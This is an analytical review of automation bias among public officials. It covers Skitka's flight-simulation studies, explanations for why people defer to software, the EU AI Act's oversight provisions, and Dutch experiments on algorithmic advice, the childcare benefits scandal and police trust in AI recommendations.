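# Automation bias in public office: why officials defer to software and how beliefs about vendors affect their checking

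## Automation bias and the path from software output to official decision

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it against other available information. In an invented example, a caseworker who handles housing benefit sees that the agency's software has flagged a claim because it matched the claimant to a payroll record with wages he never declared. She stops his payment without opening his file, which would have taken her two minutes, and he falls behind on his rent. The file holds a copy of his passport, and the date of birth in it differs from the one on the payroll record because the wages belong to another man with the same name.

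*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) names policing, immigration and welfare benefits among the fields where more sophisticated software has made automation bias a bigger problem. Simpler software can cause it too. The paper also counts the UK Post Office scandal as a case of automation bias, in which a faulty accounting system with no AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. Those who relied on the system's figures found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was wrong.

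### The term and its neighbours

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research of the 1990s. Linda Skitka's group at the University of Illinois at Chicago worked with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center to study how cockpit computers remove some human errors but create openings for others. In the group's final report to NASA, *Automation*, Skitka describes two such errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the software did not flag it. A commission error is acting on a wrong output even though other information contradicts it or could have.

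The caseworker made a commission error. If the software had failed to flag a forged tenancy agreement and she had paid the claim for that reason, she would have made an omission error. An agency may never learn of an omission error, since nobody has a reason to reopen a claim that raised no flag. Commission errors happen in different ways. One official never looks at the other information, while another sees that it contradicts the software and follows the software anyway. A reminder to open the file may help the first official but does little for someone who has already read it.

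Later definitions stress excessive reliance. Kahn and colleagues describe a tendency to "over-rely", and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, add that users discount contradictory information. The European Union's AI Act has put the term "automation bias" into law. Article 14(4)(b), which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces, concerns overseers' awareness of a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a high-risk system's output. Calling reliance excessive requires a measure of how much would have been right, and researchers disagree about that measure. A simpler test is whether the official relied on the software's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking other available information.

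Complacency, which often precedes the error, means that the user stops watching the system and the task because she expects both to go well. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to give an algorithm's output less weight than its accuracy deserves. A veteran assessor who sets aside every risk score on principle shows this aversion. Selective adherence means following an output mainly when it matches what the official already believes, for instance about a neighbourhood or a nationality. An override is a decision to depart from the output, for good reasons or bad.

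Deference means adopting an output without independently checking it, whether or not it is right. It describes how someone reached a single decision, whereas appropriate reliance is a pattern, over many decisions, of following outputs that are likely to be right and rejecting those that are likely to be wrong. The caseworker would still have deferred to the payroll match if it had been correct, but the outcome would not have shown it. A colleague who opened the passport copy, found that the dates agreed and then stopped the payment would have left the same entry in the system. Deference becomes automation bias when the official could have checked something else but relied on the output instead. An official with an empty file and no telephone number for the claimant may defer because she has no alternative.

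In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. They point out that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. An official with a deadline and an instruction to use the tool is in that position, so a survey of officials' trust in their software is weak evidence of how they use it.

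Automation bias does not explain every mistake that people make when using software. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who read MRI scans for a torn knee ligament. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

### From the vendor to the person who bears the result

The vendor is the company that builds, supplies or maintains the software. In the invented case, its engineers decided that a shared name and a shared town were enough for a match. The vendor knows how it tested that rule, how often the rule failed in the tests and which faults other customers have complained about. It can rerun the tests at any time. But it does not know the claimant and may have little idea what a caseworker does once the flag appears.

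The agency buys the software, and its managers decide which claims go through it, how strong a match must be to raise a flag, how many claims a caseworker must close in a day, and whether she must explain in writing why she disagrees with a flag. They could test the software on a few hundred old claims whose true answers they know, but they depend largely on the vendor to tell them about faults found elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues describe limited information sharing of this sort among the companies that develop, host and supply general-purpose AI, which can handle many different tasks.

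The official sees a score, a match or a flag. She also has the case file and can phone the claimant, which the vendor's engineers will not do. But she cannot measure the tool's error rate from her desk. She also cannot tell whether the vendor has already fixed a fault or does not yet know about it.

The claimant has the best evidence, because he knows the wages are not his and could prove it, but he is the last to hear about the match. By then the payment has stopped, and perhaps nobody tells him that software had a part in it.

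The AI Act divides the work similarly between the company that develops a system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). Article 14(4), quoted in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a form that enables people to oversee it. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent people. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the provider's duty as design and the deployer's as organisation. The Act does not settle much in practice yet, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027 only contracts will determine whether the human safeguard is real, if anything does.

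Automation bias can enter at any of these points before the decision reaches the affected person. Kahn and colleagues sort its causes into the user, the technical design and the organisation, which correspond roughly to the official, the vendor and the agency. They refer to hundreds of incidents in which organisations deployed automated systems without adequate training, clear communication about the system's limits or policies for its use. An official who accepts a flag without checking it may therefore not have been told of any reason to question it.

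### Why following the software is not in itself a bias

Suppose that a tool gives the right answer in 90 of 100 claims, and that an official working without it gets 80 right. If she had to either always follow the tool or always ignore it, she ought to follow it, and it would be odd to call that a bias. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the higher of these two scores as its baseline. It is the best score a rational person could expect if she had to rely on either the tool or her own judgment for every case, without looking at the cases individually.

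But the caseworker can check the file. Suppose that in seven of the tool's ten errors the file holds evidence like the passport copy, and that she would have decided those seven claims correctly on her own. If she opens every file, rejects the output where the file contradicts it and follows the tool otherwise, she gets 97 claims right. Each time she skips the check on one of those seven, she makes an avoidable error, even though following the tool still beats her unaided judgement. She will also get the other three claims wrong, but their files contain no evidence of the error for her to miss.

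Whether the check is worth making depends on how long it takes and how much harm it prevents. At two minutes a file, she spends 200 minutes to catch seven errors, or a little under half an hour for each. That seems worthwhile when an error would lose a household its rent money. It might be too long for a tool that sorts incoming post, where a clerk could reasonably skip the check.

It also matters which outputs she rejects. In the example, the tool and the unaided official disagree on 24 claims; the tool is right in 17 of them and she is right in seven. Ideally she would follow the tool in exactly those 17. If she instead picked 17 of the 24 at random and followed the tool in those, she would make about 87 correct decisions on average, fewer than if she had always followed the tool. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish the loss caused by relying on a tool too much or too little from the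 loss caused by failing to tell its good advice from its bad. The official who picks at random relies on the tool as often as she should, so her whole loss is of the second kind.

They object for the same reason to the common definition of appropriate reliance, which asks people to accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. An official doesn't know whether the advice is correct when she has to decide. She can only judge how likely it is to be correct from the tool's general record and the case in front of her, and she can be mistaken about either.

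### Right and wrong outputs need separate counts

The table sets out the same 100 claims under four ways of working.

| How the official works | Right outputs she agrees with (of 90) | Wrong outputs she rejects (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 73 | 7 | 80 |
| Follows every output | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Catches seven errors but also rejects seven right outputs | 83 | 7 | 90 |
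| Checks the file and otherwise follows the tool | 90 | 7 | 97 |

Two of these officials score 90, but one never catches an error, while the other catches most of them but also overrides correct answers. A manager who looked only at accuracy could not tell them apart, and would not know whether the office needed more checking or better checking. The rate of agreement is no more informative, because an official who agrees with the tool on 90 of 100 claims may have rejected its ten errors and scored 100, or rejected ten of its correct answers and scored 80.

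Experiments show the same masking. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right in 75 per cent of trials. One group saw only the system's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, with a written explanation for each. People with the fuller display made more correct decisions (66.9 per cent against 61.8), but this is weak evidence for the value of transparency because they had mostly become more willing to agree with the system. They followed right advice more often (77.4 per cent against 67.8) and rejected wrong advice less often (35.4 per cent against 43.8). The fall in rejections is less certain, because a test across all four groups did not detect it, although pooling the groups that saw separate verdicts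 did show a drop. Accepting all the advice would have given a score of 75 per cent, higher than any group's.

Skitka's early flight-simulation work shows the same pattern. Students with an automated aid scored higher overall than students without one (88.67 against 83.68 out of 100), but they missed far more of the six events that the aid failed to announce (2.44 against 0.18 on average).

Even separate counts do not show influence, because officials can agree with the software without relying on it. If the caseworker had already concluded from the file that the claimant was hiding wages, the flag changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) holds that one cannot infer reliance when a person's first judgement matches the advice. Researchers therefore ask for one decision before they show the advice and another afterwards, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review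 did. An agency whose staff see the flag as soon as they open a claim has no record of their first judgement. Its logs can show how often officials agreed with the software and, once the truth is known, how often they were right to agree, but not how many would have decided the same way without it.

The official in the 90/80 example also doesn't know how many catchable errors remain. Her two minutes of checking are worthwhile if there are seven in every hundred claims, but wasted if there are none. She has to rely on her beliefs about the tool, and such beliefs do seem to affect checking. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions. That experiment concerned attitudes to AI in general, but an official may also have views about her software's vendor. She may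 check less if she believes that a diligent vendor has already found and fixed the faults, and may start checking again if she sees a vendor answer publicly for an error, for instance by paying damages.

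## Why people follow a machine they know can be wrong

An official can know that her software makes mistakes and still follow it when it is wrong. The caseworker in the housing benefit example may have seen a dozen bad payroll matches before she stopped the wrong man's payment. Psychologists have four main explanations for this. She may be focused on another task. She may be saving herself the effort of opening the file. She may think the software has better judgment than she does. Or she may feel that the match is not her responsibility, because it came from software that someone else answers for.

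A single error doesn't show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers have to change the circumstances and see whether the errors go away. The table shows what one would expect if each explanation were the only correct one.

| Explanation | The contrary evidence is already in front of her | She has no other task | She has a low opinion of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her attention is elsewhere | Errors mostly stop | Errors mostly stop | Errors continue while other work keeps her busy |
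| Checking takes effort | Errors mostly stop | Errors continue if checking is laborious | Errors fall, because checking seems more worthwhile |
| The machine is an authority | Errors continue | Errors continue | Errors mostly stop |
| Responsibility has passed to the machine | Errors continue | Errors continue | Errors continue if someone else will answer for them |

### Eighty students with an imperfect aid

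The flight simulation in Skitka's report to NASA measured both omission and commission errors. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. Throughout, they used a joystick to keep a symbol for their own aircraft lined up with a moving target. They also had to press one button each time the aircraft passed a marker on a map, another when a gauge went into its red zone, and a reset button when three gauges did so together. If a student didn't respond to a gauge event, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. The eight flights included 100 of these events.

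Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response, and the other half had no aid. The experimenters told those with the aid that it might miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it, even though any response, including a wrong one, counted as noticing. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one of them never followed a wrong instruction, and 23.1 per cent followed all six.

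They nevertheless did better overall, because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong.

| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid's instruction was wrong | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(The figure of about six for the unaided students is their total minus the rows above it.) The aid helped its users get about 11 more events right where it was correct, and led them to get about six more wrong where it was not. It was wrong on 12 of the 100 events. At those rates, it would have stopped helping if it had been wrong on roughly one event in five, assuming that the students did not become more careful as its errors increased. The true threshold may be higher, because the 12 faulty events seem to have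 been easy ones. Unaided students got nearly all of them right but only 82 per cent of the other 88.

On average, the students underrated the aid. It announced 94 per cent of the events, and 94 per cent of its instructions were correct, but their average estimates of these figures were 81.35 and 81.89 per cent. People can therefore make these errors without overrating the software. The students still thought the aid was fairly reliable, but they knew that another source on the same screen was always right.

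Beliefs may still have made a difference within the aided group. In Skitka's table, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer omission errors (a correlation of −0.35) and fewer commission errors (−0.44). In the text, she concludes the opposite, that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. Even if the table is right, it is unclear whether the belief or the checking came first, because the students gave their estimates after the flights, and anyone who had been checking the gauges would have noticed more of the aid's faults.

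### Attention on another task

The students had to manage a joystick, and the aid could do the monitoring for them. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) made this competition for attention central to their explanation in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate subjects, and analysed the mental processes involved. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

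In one model, the problem begins when an operator trusts the system too much. Consciously or not, she shifts attention from the task the machine seems to be handling to her manual work. Because she is not watching the gauge, she can then miss an event when the aid stays silent or press the button when it raises a false alarm.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) summarises the system and task features that Parasuraman and Manzey identified as affecting automation bias. Bias increases when the software recommends a specific action instead of helping with the analysis, and when users are not shown its confidence level for each case. Workload, time limits, the perceived seriousness of the event, the division of accountability and differences between individuals also affect it. A payroll flag that recommends stopping a payment, without showing the caseworker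 how strong the match is, has both of the design features that increase bias.

The word "overtrust" describes what Skitka's students did better than what they believed. They rated the aid as less reliable than it was, but still left too much of the monitoring to it. An agency that surveyed such people about the aid's accuracy would find them suitably sceptical and could miss their overreliance on it.

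Parasuraman and Manzey report that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. One likely reason is that people who practice with a good tool have little reason to check it. In the flight simulation, someone who always followed the aid and never looked at the gauges would have been right 88 times in 100.

Studies of professionals have produced conflicting results on whether experience reduces automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and others in which wrong computer recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, but the less experienced were more likely to follow the recommendations. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots of highly computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission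 errors, and found that the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

Divided attention cannot be the whole explanation, because the errors also occur when people have only one thing to do. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, found automation bias in single tasks such as looking for cancer on scans and interpreting the electrical trace of a heartbeat. Skitka's results also count against the explanation, though less strongly. If the students had erred because they had too much to do, those who found the task hardest should have followed wrong instructions most often, but those who found it easier followed more of them. A caseworker reading a claim is in some ways more like the person reading the heart trace than the student with the joystick. She has other claims waiting, but nothing prevents her from looking at this one for two minutes.

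Some workloads prevent officials from checking a system's output. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload are not automation bias, even when there is evidence against the output. Their example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to produce lists of potential targets in Gaza, where analysts reportedly approved some targets after a few seconds. They write that if the analysts had no time to verify the output, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. The distinction also matters in a benefits office, because only managers can fix the problem when an official has thirty seconds for each claim.

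### The effort of looking

People with a single task may also fail to check a machine's answer because checking takes effort. Mosier and colleagues defined automation bias in 1998 as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement" for vigilant information seeking. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and the definition rests on the idea that people avoid mental work when they can. The machine's answer is already there, whereas finding out whether it is right takes time and thought. On this view, people can rely on software without admiring it, as long as they find it convenient and usually good enough.

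If that is correct, people should stop making commission errors when they don't have to look for the contrary evidence. Skitka tested this with three sets of written scenarios. Participants read the computer's recommendation, the gauge readings and how reliable each source was, then chose which source to follow. If they still preferred the computer, they must be discounting the other evidence, but if the preference disappeared, the errors in the flight simulation had probably come from a failure to look.

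Seventy students read the aircraft scenario. After a loud bang and a smell of smoke, the computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student made 18 choices between the computer and the gauges, with each source correct 50, 80 or 90 per cent of the time and an airport either near or far away. Choices for the computer scored +1 and choices for the gauges −1. The average was 0.01, which means the students had almost no overall preference for either source. They mostly followed whichever was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference.

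The students fell into two groups that the average does not show, with scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33. A person would get one of these scores by always following the more reliable source and, in the six choices where the two were equally reliable, always siding with the gauges or always with the computer. The students may therefore have used the evidence sensibly and broken ties by habit. Some students preferred the machine, but on this reading their preference decided only the choices where the two sources were equally reliable.

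The other two scenarios tested a rival explanation, that the students preferred acting to waiting. In the flight simulation, the aid had usually prompted people to act, while the gauges had usually indicated that they should do nothing or something else. Skitka therefore varied which source called for action. In one scenario, 69 students imagined driving home at night in a new car when either its computer or its gauges indicated that the oil pressure had failed. In the other, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear power plant and had to decide whether to shut down a reactor.

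Again, students showed no overall preference for the computer (the averages were −0.01 and 0.04), but they did prefer action. In the reactor scenario, they leaned towards whichever source recommended a shutdown, whether the computer (0.36) or the gauges (−0.38). This preference was stronger when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students tended to pull over on a warning from either source if the neighbourhood was safe, sometimes against the more reliable source. This tendency disappeared when stopping was dangerous.

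This second finding makes the caseworker's error harder to explain. The flag recommends that she stop the payment, and she may follow it because acting seems safer than leaving a possible fraud alone. Whether it seems safer depends on whose risk she has in mind, because stopping the payment protects the agency's money but endangers the claimant's tenancy.

Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulation had cut their analysis short and had not discounted what the gauges showed. The scenarios make that plausible but do not establish it, because they differed from the simulation in more than the effort needed to check the evidence. The students saw a reliability figure for both sources before every choice, whereas an official comparing a payroll flag with a passport copy has no such figures. The students also had unlimited time and no aircraft to fly. The experiment shows that people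 can weigh a machine fairly against other evidence when someone lays out both for them. It does not show what they do when they come across contrary evidence themselves and have to judge how much weight to give it.

The students' own reports also leave it unclear whether the aid saved them effort. Students with and without the aid said they had found the simulation equally difficult and had tried equally hard, and the aid did not improve their steering. These results do not rule out a saving, because the questions about effort covered whether students had tried to track better and respond faster on every trial. A student could try hard at both and still skip comparing each instruction with the gauges.

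### The machine as an authority

Some people see the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway, giving its output a higher standing than the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias and trace it to an unwarranted transfer of trust from the person to the system. Their "weak" form is the failure to consult readily available evidence, which they compare to negligence.

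The best-known example is *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), a flight simulator study of how computerised checklists affect pilots' decisions about shutting down an engine. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 per cent did so even though their instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake. Skitka modelled her aircraft scenario on this study. Students who read her scenario on paper dealt with the conflict sensibly, but most pilots who had to find it in a cockpit while using the automated checklist did not.

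The percentages may come from very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes a NASA simulator trial in which twelve crews from one airline flew a routine trip with a paper checklist or one of two electronic versions. One electronic version required the pilots to acknowledge each item, and the other marked completed items automatically. The shared authors and subject suggest that the engine-fire results came from the same trial. If they did, and if the crews were divided evenly, four crews used each checklist, and the famous difference is between three crews and one. That would be too few for a precise estimate, though later experiments with many more participants found the same kind of error.

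The percentages also don't show what the pilots were thinking. A crew would have shut down the wrong engine whether it never looked at the engine instruments or looked and decided to believe the checklist instead. Only the second case would show that pilots treat the machine as an authority.

During the Iraq War in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues write that the operators followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. But a faulty display is weaker evidence against the classification than a sign that the particular aircraft was friendly, so the case does not show that the operators rejected a better source of information.

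Studies of people's beliefs help explain when a computer's authority matters. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people who thought computers were better at making decisions committed somewhat more commission errors, but they considered the relationship weak. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in earlier work by Skitka's group, such beliefs strongly predicted whether people followed a computer that contradicted the available information. In that earlier work, all the relevant data were easy to see. Attention and effort mattered more when information was harder to obtain.

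This suggests that the explanations apply at different moments. Attention and effort determine whether the caseworker opens the file. Her opinion of the software matters more once she is looking at the passport copy and must decide whether a different date of birth is a clerical slip or proof of a bad match. If so, showing the passport details on the same screen as the flag would prevent some errors and reveal others, made by officials who see the discrepancy but assume the system has already accounted for it.

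That assumption need not come from using the software. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, people can overtrust a system because of good experience with it or because of its reputation for being capable and reliable. An official on her first day with a tool has only its reputation to go on, including whatever she has heard about the company that makes it. Experience can also reduce trust. A 2015 study by Dietvorst and others, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found that people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes may avoid it even when it outperforms them. Skitka's students seem to have had only part of this reaction, since they rated the aid as less reliable because of its faults but kept obeying it.

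### Responsibility handed to the machine

An official who thinks poorly of the software may still follow it if she feels that she isn't responsible for its errors. For example, she may know that one match in ten is wrong but check carelessly because she thinks finding the errors is the job of the matching system or the people who maintain it.

Skitka asked the aided students whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66, the strongest relationship in the study). She came to see both kinds of error as problems of vigilance and diffused responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible for a task when someone or something else shares it.

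The correlation is less informative than its size suggests. A student who had stopped watching the gauges for any reason, such as the joystick taking up her attention, could truthfully say afterwards that the aid had allowed her to off-load them. The belief that the aid made one's responses more accurate had almost the same correlations with error (0.44 and 0.59), and Skitka did not separate the two beliefs. The belief about accuracy was also correct for most events, so it would be harsh to call it a misjudgement.

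A better test would change who is responsible but keep the tool the same. Skitka's next study did something like this by adding a second crew member, which did not change the number of errors. Other researchers have made participants answerable for their decisions. Students in a laboratory are a poor guide to how strongly people want to shift responsibility, because nobody lost money or had to be blamed if they missed a gauge. A caseworker works among people who could plausibly be responsible in her place, including a manager who ordered the use of the tool and a vendor contracted to keep it working.

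### Advice from current AI systems

The older experiments used alarms and checklists that gave short instructions, while current AI systems also give reasons. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues offers little evidence that reasons make mistakes easier to catch. People who saw the system's separate verdicts and written explanations still accepted about 65 per cent of its wrong advice. Skitka's students had obeyed the same proportion of wrong instructions (3.92 of six).

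The two figures match partly by coincidence. Unaided students in the flight simulation handled almost all of those events correctly, so the aid must have caused most of the aided students' errors. Judging whether a used car is overpriced is harder, and some of the people who agreed with a wrong verdict would have made the same mistake alone. People still tend to accept wrong outputs despite the change in technology, but those judging cars also rejected enough correct advice to score well below the system itself, whereas Skitka's aided students scored almost exactly the same as their aid.

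The result also suggests that putting more information on the screen may not help people catch errors. Skitka's scenarios suggested that people use contrary evidence well once they can see it, but here people saw more and apparently rejected fewer wrong verdicts. However, the additional material was the AI system's own account of the photographs and the technical data. Unlike the gauges, it did not provide an independent check, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer can make the answer more convincing.

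People's opinions of AI may also affect how well they check current systems. In the experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, people who viewed AI more favourably corrected fewer of its wrong suggestions. This fits the signs in Skitka's table better than it fits her text. The result does not show that the favourable view made people correct fewer errors, because people who like AI may also differ from others in how much they enjoy checking things.

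Both experiments tested only what people do with a wrong suggestion, not what they miss when the system makes no suggestion. The flight simulation is still the more relevant evidence for an agency whose software flags a few claims and passes the rest without a warning.

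## What studies of officials have found

The students in Skitka's flight simulation were new to the task and had nothing to lose if they obeyed a bad instruction. A caseworker may have done her job for years before the software arrived, and she may have to defend her decisions to a manager or a court. That could make her harder to mislead, or she could be too busy to check the software's output. Since 2020, researchers have studied civil servants, police officers, officer cadets and child-welfare workers. Most report little deference, but they did not all measure the same thing, and few observed officials who had to search for evidence against an output.

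### Advice from an algorithm or from a person

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined sitting on the board of a secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. They chose whose contract would end. For each teacher they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The instructions described the scores as 95 per cent accurate. A random half of the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had.

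The three scores were 4, 6 and 8. The teacher with the 4 never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose between following the scores and following the evaluations. The researchers counted participants as following the score if they dismissed the teacher with the 4.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
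| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The citizens are relevant here because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers. They followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the consultants. With both groups of citizens combined, the rates were 11.1 and 10.5 per cent, although the researchers probably could not have detected a true difference much smaller than five percentage points. The civil servants, who worked for ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies, followed the algorithm significantly less often than the consultants. The abstract describes this result as supporting the earlier findings on automation bias, meaning that the researchers again did not find the bias.

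The experiments test whether people give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. They cannot show whether people gave the score too much or too little weight, because there was no correct choice of which of the three teachers to dismiss. A participant who believed the 95 per cent figure had a good reason to prefer the score to a few lines from a personnel officer, so the large majority who overrode the score may have been ignoring a useful tool.

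Participants also saw both pieces of evidence side by side in one small table. Skitka's students, who read her scenarios under similar conditions, also showed almost no overall preference for the computer. The Dutch results extend that finding to working officials, but we cannot tell from them what a civil servant would do if the score appeared on her screen and she had to open a file to read the written evaluation.

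Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest another reason why they did not find the bias seen in aviation and health care. Pilots and hospital staff use reliable automation every day, whereas only 21 per cent of the citizens who received the algorithm's advice knew that public bodies used algorithms. Officials might defer more once they have worked with a good system for some time. That is plausible, but there is some evidence against it from Kentucky, which made risk scores a mandatory part of pre-trial decisions in 2011. A 2018 study by Stevenson, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite, found that judges there released more defendants at first but had almost returned to their old habits within a few years.

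### Selective adherence and the childcare benefits scandal

An official who overrides most scores can still do harm if she follows the rest because they fit a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this selective adherence in the March 2020 experiment by varying the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname, while others saw El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent.

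Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent followed the score when it counted against El Amrani and 8.6 per cent when it counted against a teacher with a Dutch name. The evidence for a real difference is weak. The difference was statistically significant on the one-sided test the researchers had planned (p = 0.042) but not on a two-sided test (p = 0.083). When they removed people who had not read the task properly, the rates were 9.5 and 7 per cent, and the smaller gap was no longer significant.

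Most of the gap came from participants who thought they were reading consultants' scores. They followed the score against El Amrani in 12.9 per cent of cases and against a Dutch name in 6.2 per cent. For the algorithm's scores, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 per cent. The researchers had expected a larger gap with the algorithm, because people might feel free to act on a prejudice when a score seems neutral. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, so the researchers conclude that selective adherence occurs with both kinds of advice. But the results for the algorithm group alone show hardly any sign of it.

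Before the researchers could repeat the experiment with civil servants, a scandal over childcare benefits brought down the Dutch government. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to pick out high-risk applications, partly on the basis of nationality. Staff then examined the flagged applications by hand and sometimes asked the applicants for more information. They wrongly accused many families of fraud, often families of Moroccan, Turkish or Dutch Antillean origin, and demanded repayments that could reach tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt or broke up. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned in mid-January 2021. The researchers began sending the survey to civil servants on 2 February.

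Alon-Barkat and Busuioc regard the scandal as an example of selective adherence. They report that the Dutch data protection authority ruled both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations discriminatory. This shows that a human check did not stop the harm. Showing selective adherence would also require evidence that officials dismissed flags more readily when the family was of Dutch origin. Officials who accepted every flag would also have harmed mostly minority families, because the algorithm flagged so many of them.

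The civil servants showed the opposite pattern to the citizens. Among the 1,203 of Dutch descent, 5.0 per cent followed the score against El Amrani and 8.3 per cent followed it against a teacher with a Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. They note that a third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the consultants, a smaller difference that was no longer statistically significant.

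This explanation is a conjecture. The researchers had not surveyed civil servants before the scandal, so they cannot separate its effect from any lasting difference between civil servants and citizens. The people who had not heard of public algorithms may have differed from the others in many ways, and a real difference is harder to detect in a smaller group. Civil servants may also have hidden a prejudice because the invitation came from a panel with links to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc discuss this possibility but find the scandal a more plausible explanation. If they are right, officials in many agencies became more careful because they saw one agency's failure exposed, although the government, not a software company, answered for it.

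Real court decisions also show signs of selective adherence. Stevenson found that Kentucky judges were more likely to accept a low risk score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a Black one. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites a 2019 paper by Albright that found the same difference in overrides and also found that judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often. These patterns may have another explanation, because judges see things that a score leaves out, and the cases may have differed in those things.

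### Advice that fits an officer's intuition

Some of an official's beliefs come from training and long practice rather than stereotypes. *‘Just like I thought’*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, studied how police officers respond when advice contradicts such beliefs. In 2021, 124 Dutch officers read up to three short scenarios about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, they had to help close off the area by going to one of two locations. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended a location.

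The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which location they would normally choose. For example, officers said that cash-machine robbers nearly always escape by motorway in a fast car, so the location near the motorway matched their intuition. The system recommended the expected location in some cases and the other location in the rest. It sometimes added a short explanation, such as that robbers often flee by motorway.

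Officers trusted the advice more when it matched their professional intuition. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust was about 5.3 for matching advice, with or without an explanation. For contradictory advice, it was 4.73 without an explanation and 4.98 with one. The effect of matching was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the effect of explanations was not (p = 0.328). Explanations may still have a small benefit that the experiment's 294 responses were too few to detect.

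Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, the habit of accepting information that supports what one already thinks, and that automation bias is less of a risk in frontline work than in fields such as aviation. Their results support a weaker claim, that officers trust advice less when it contradicts their views. Officers still rated contradictory advice above the middle of the scale, so they did not trust only the advice they agreed with. It is also reasonable to trust a source less when it contradicts what one has good grounds to believe.

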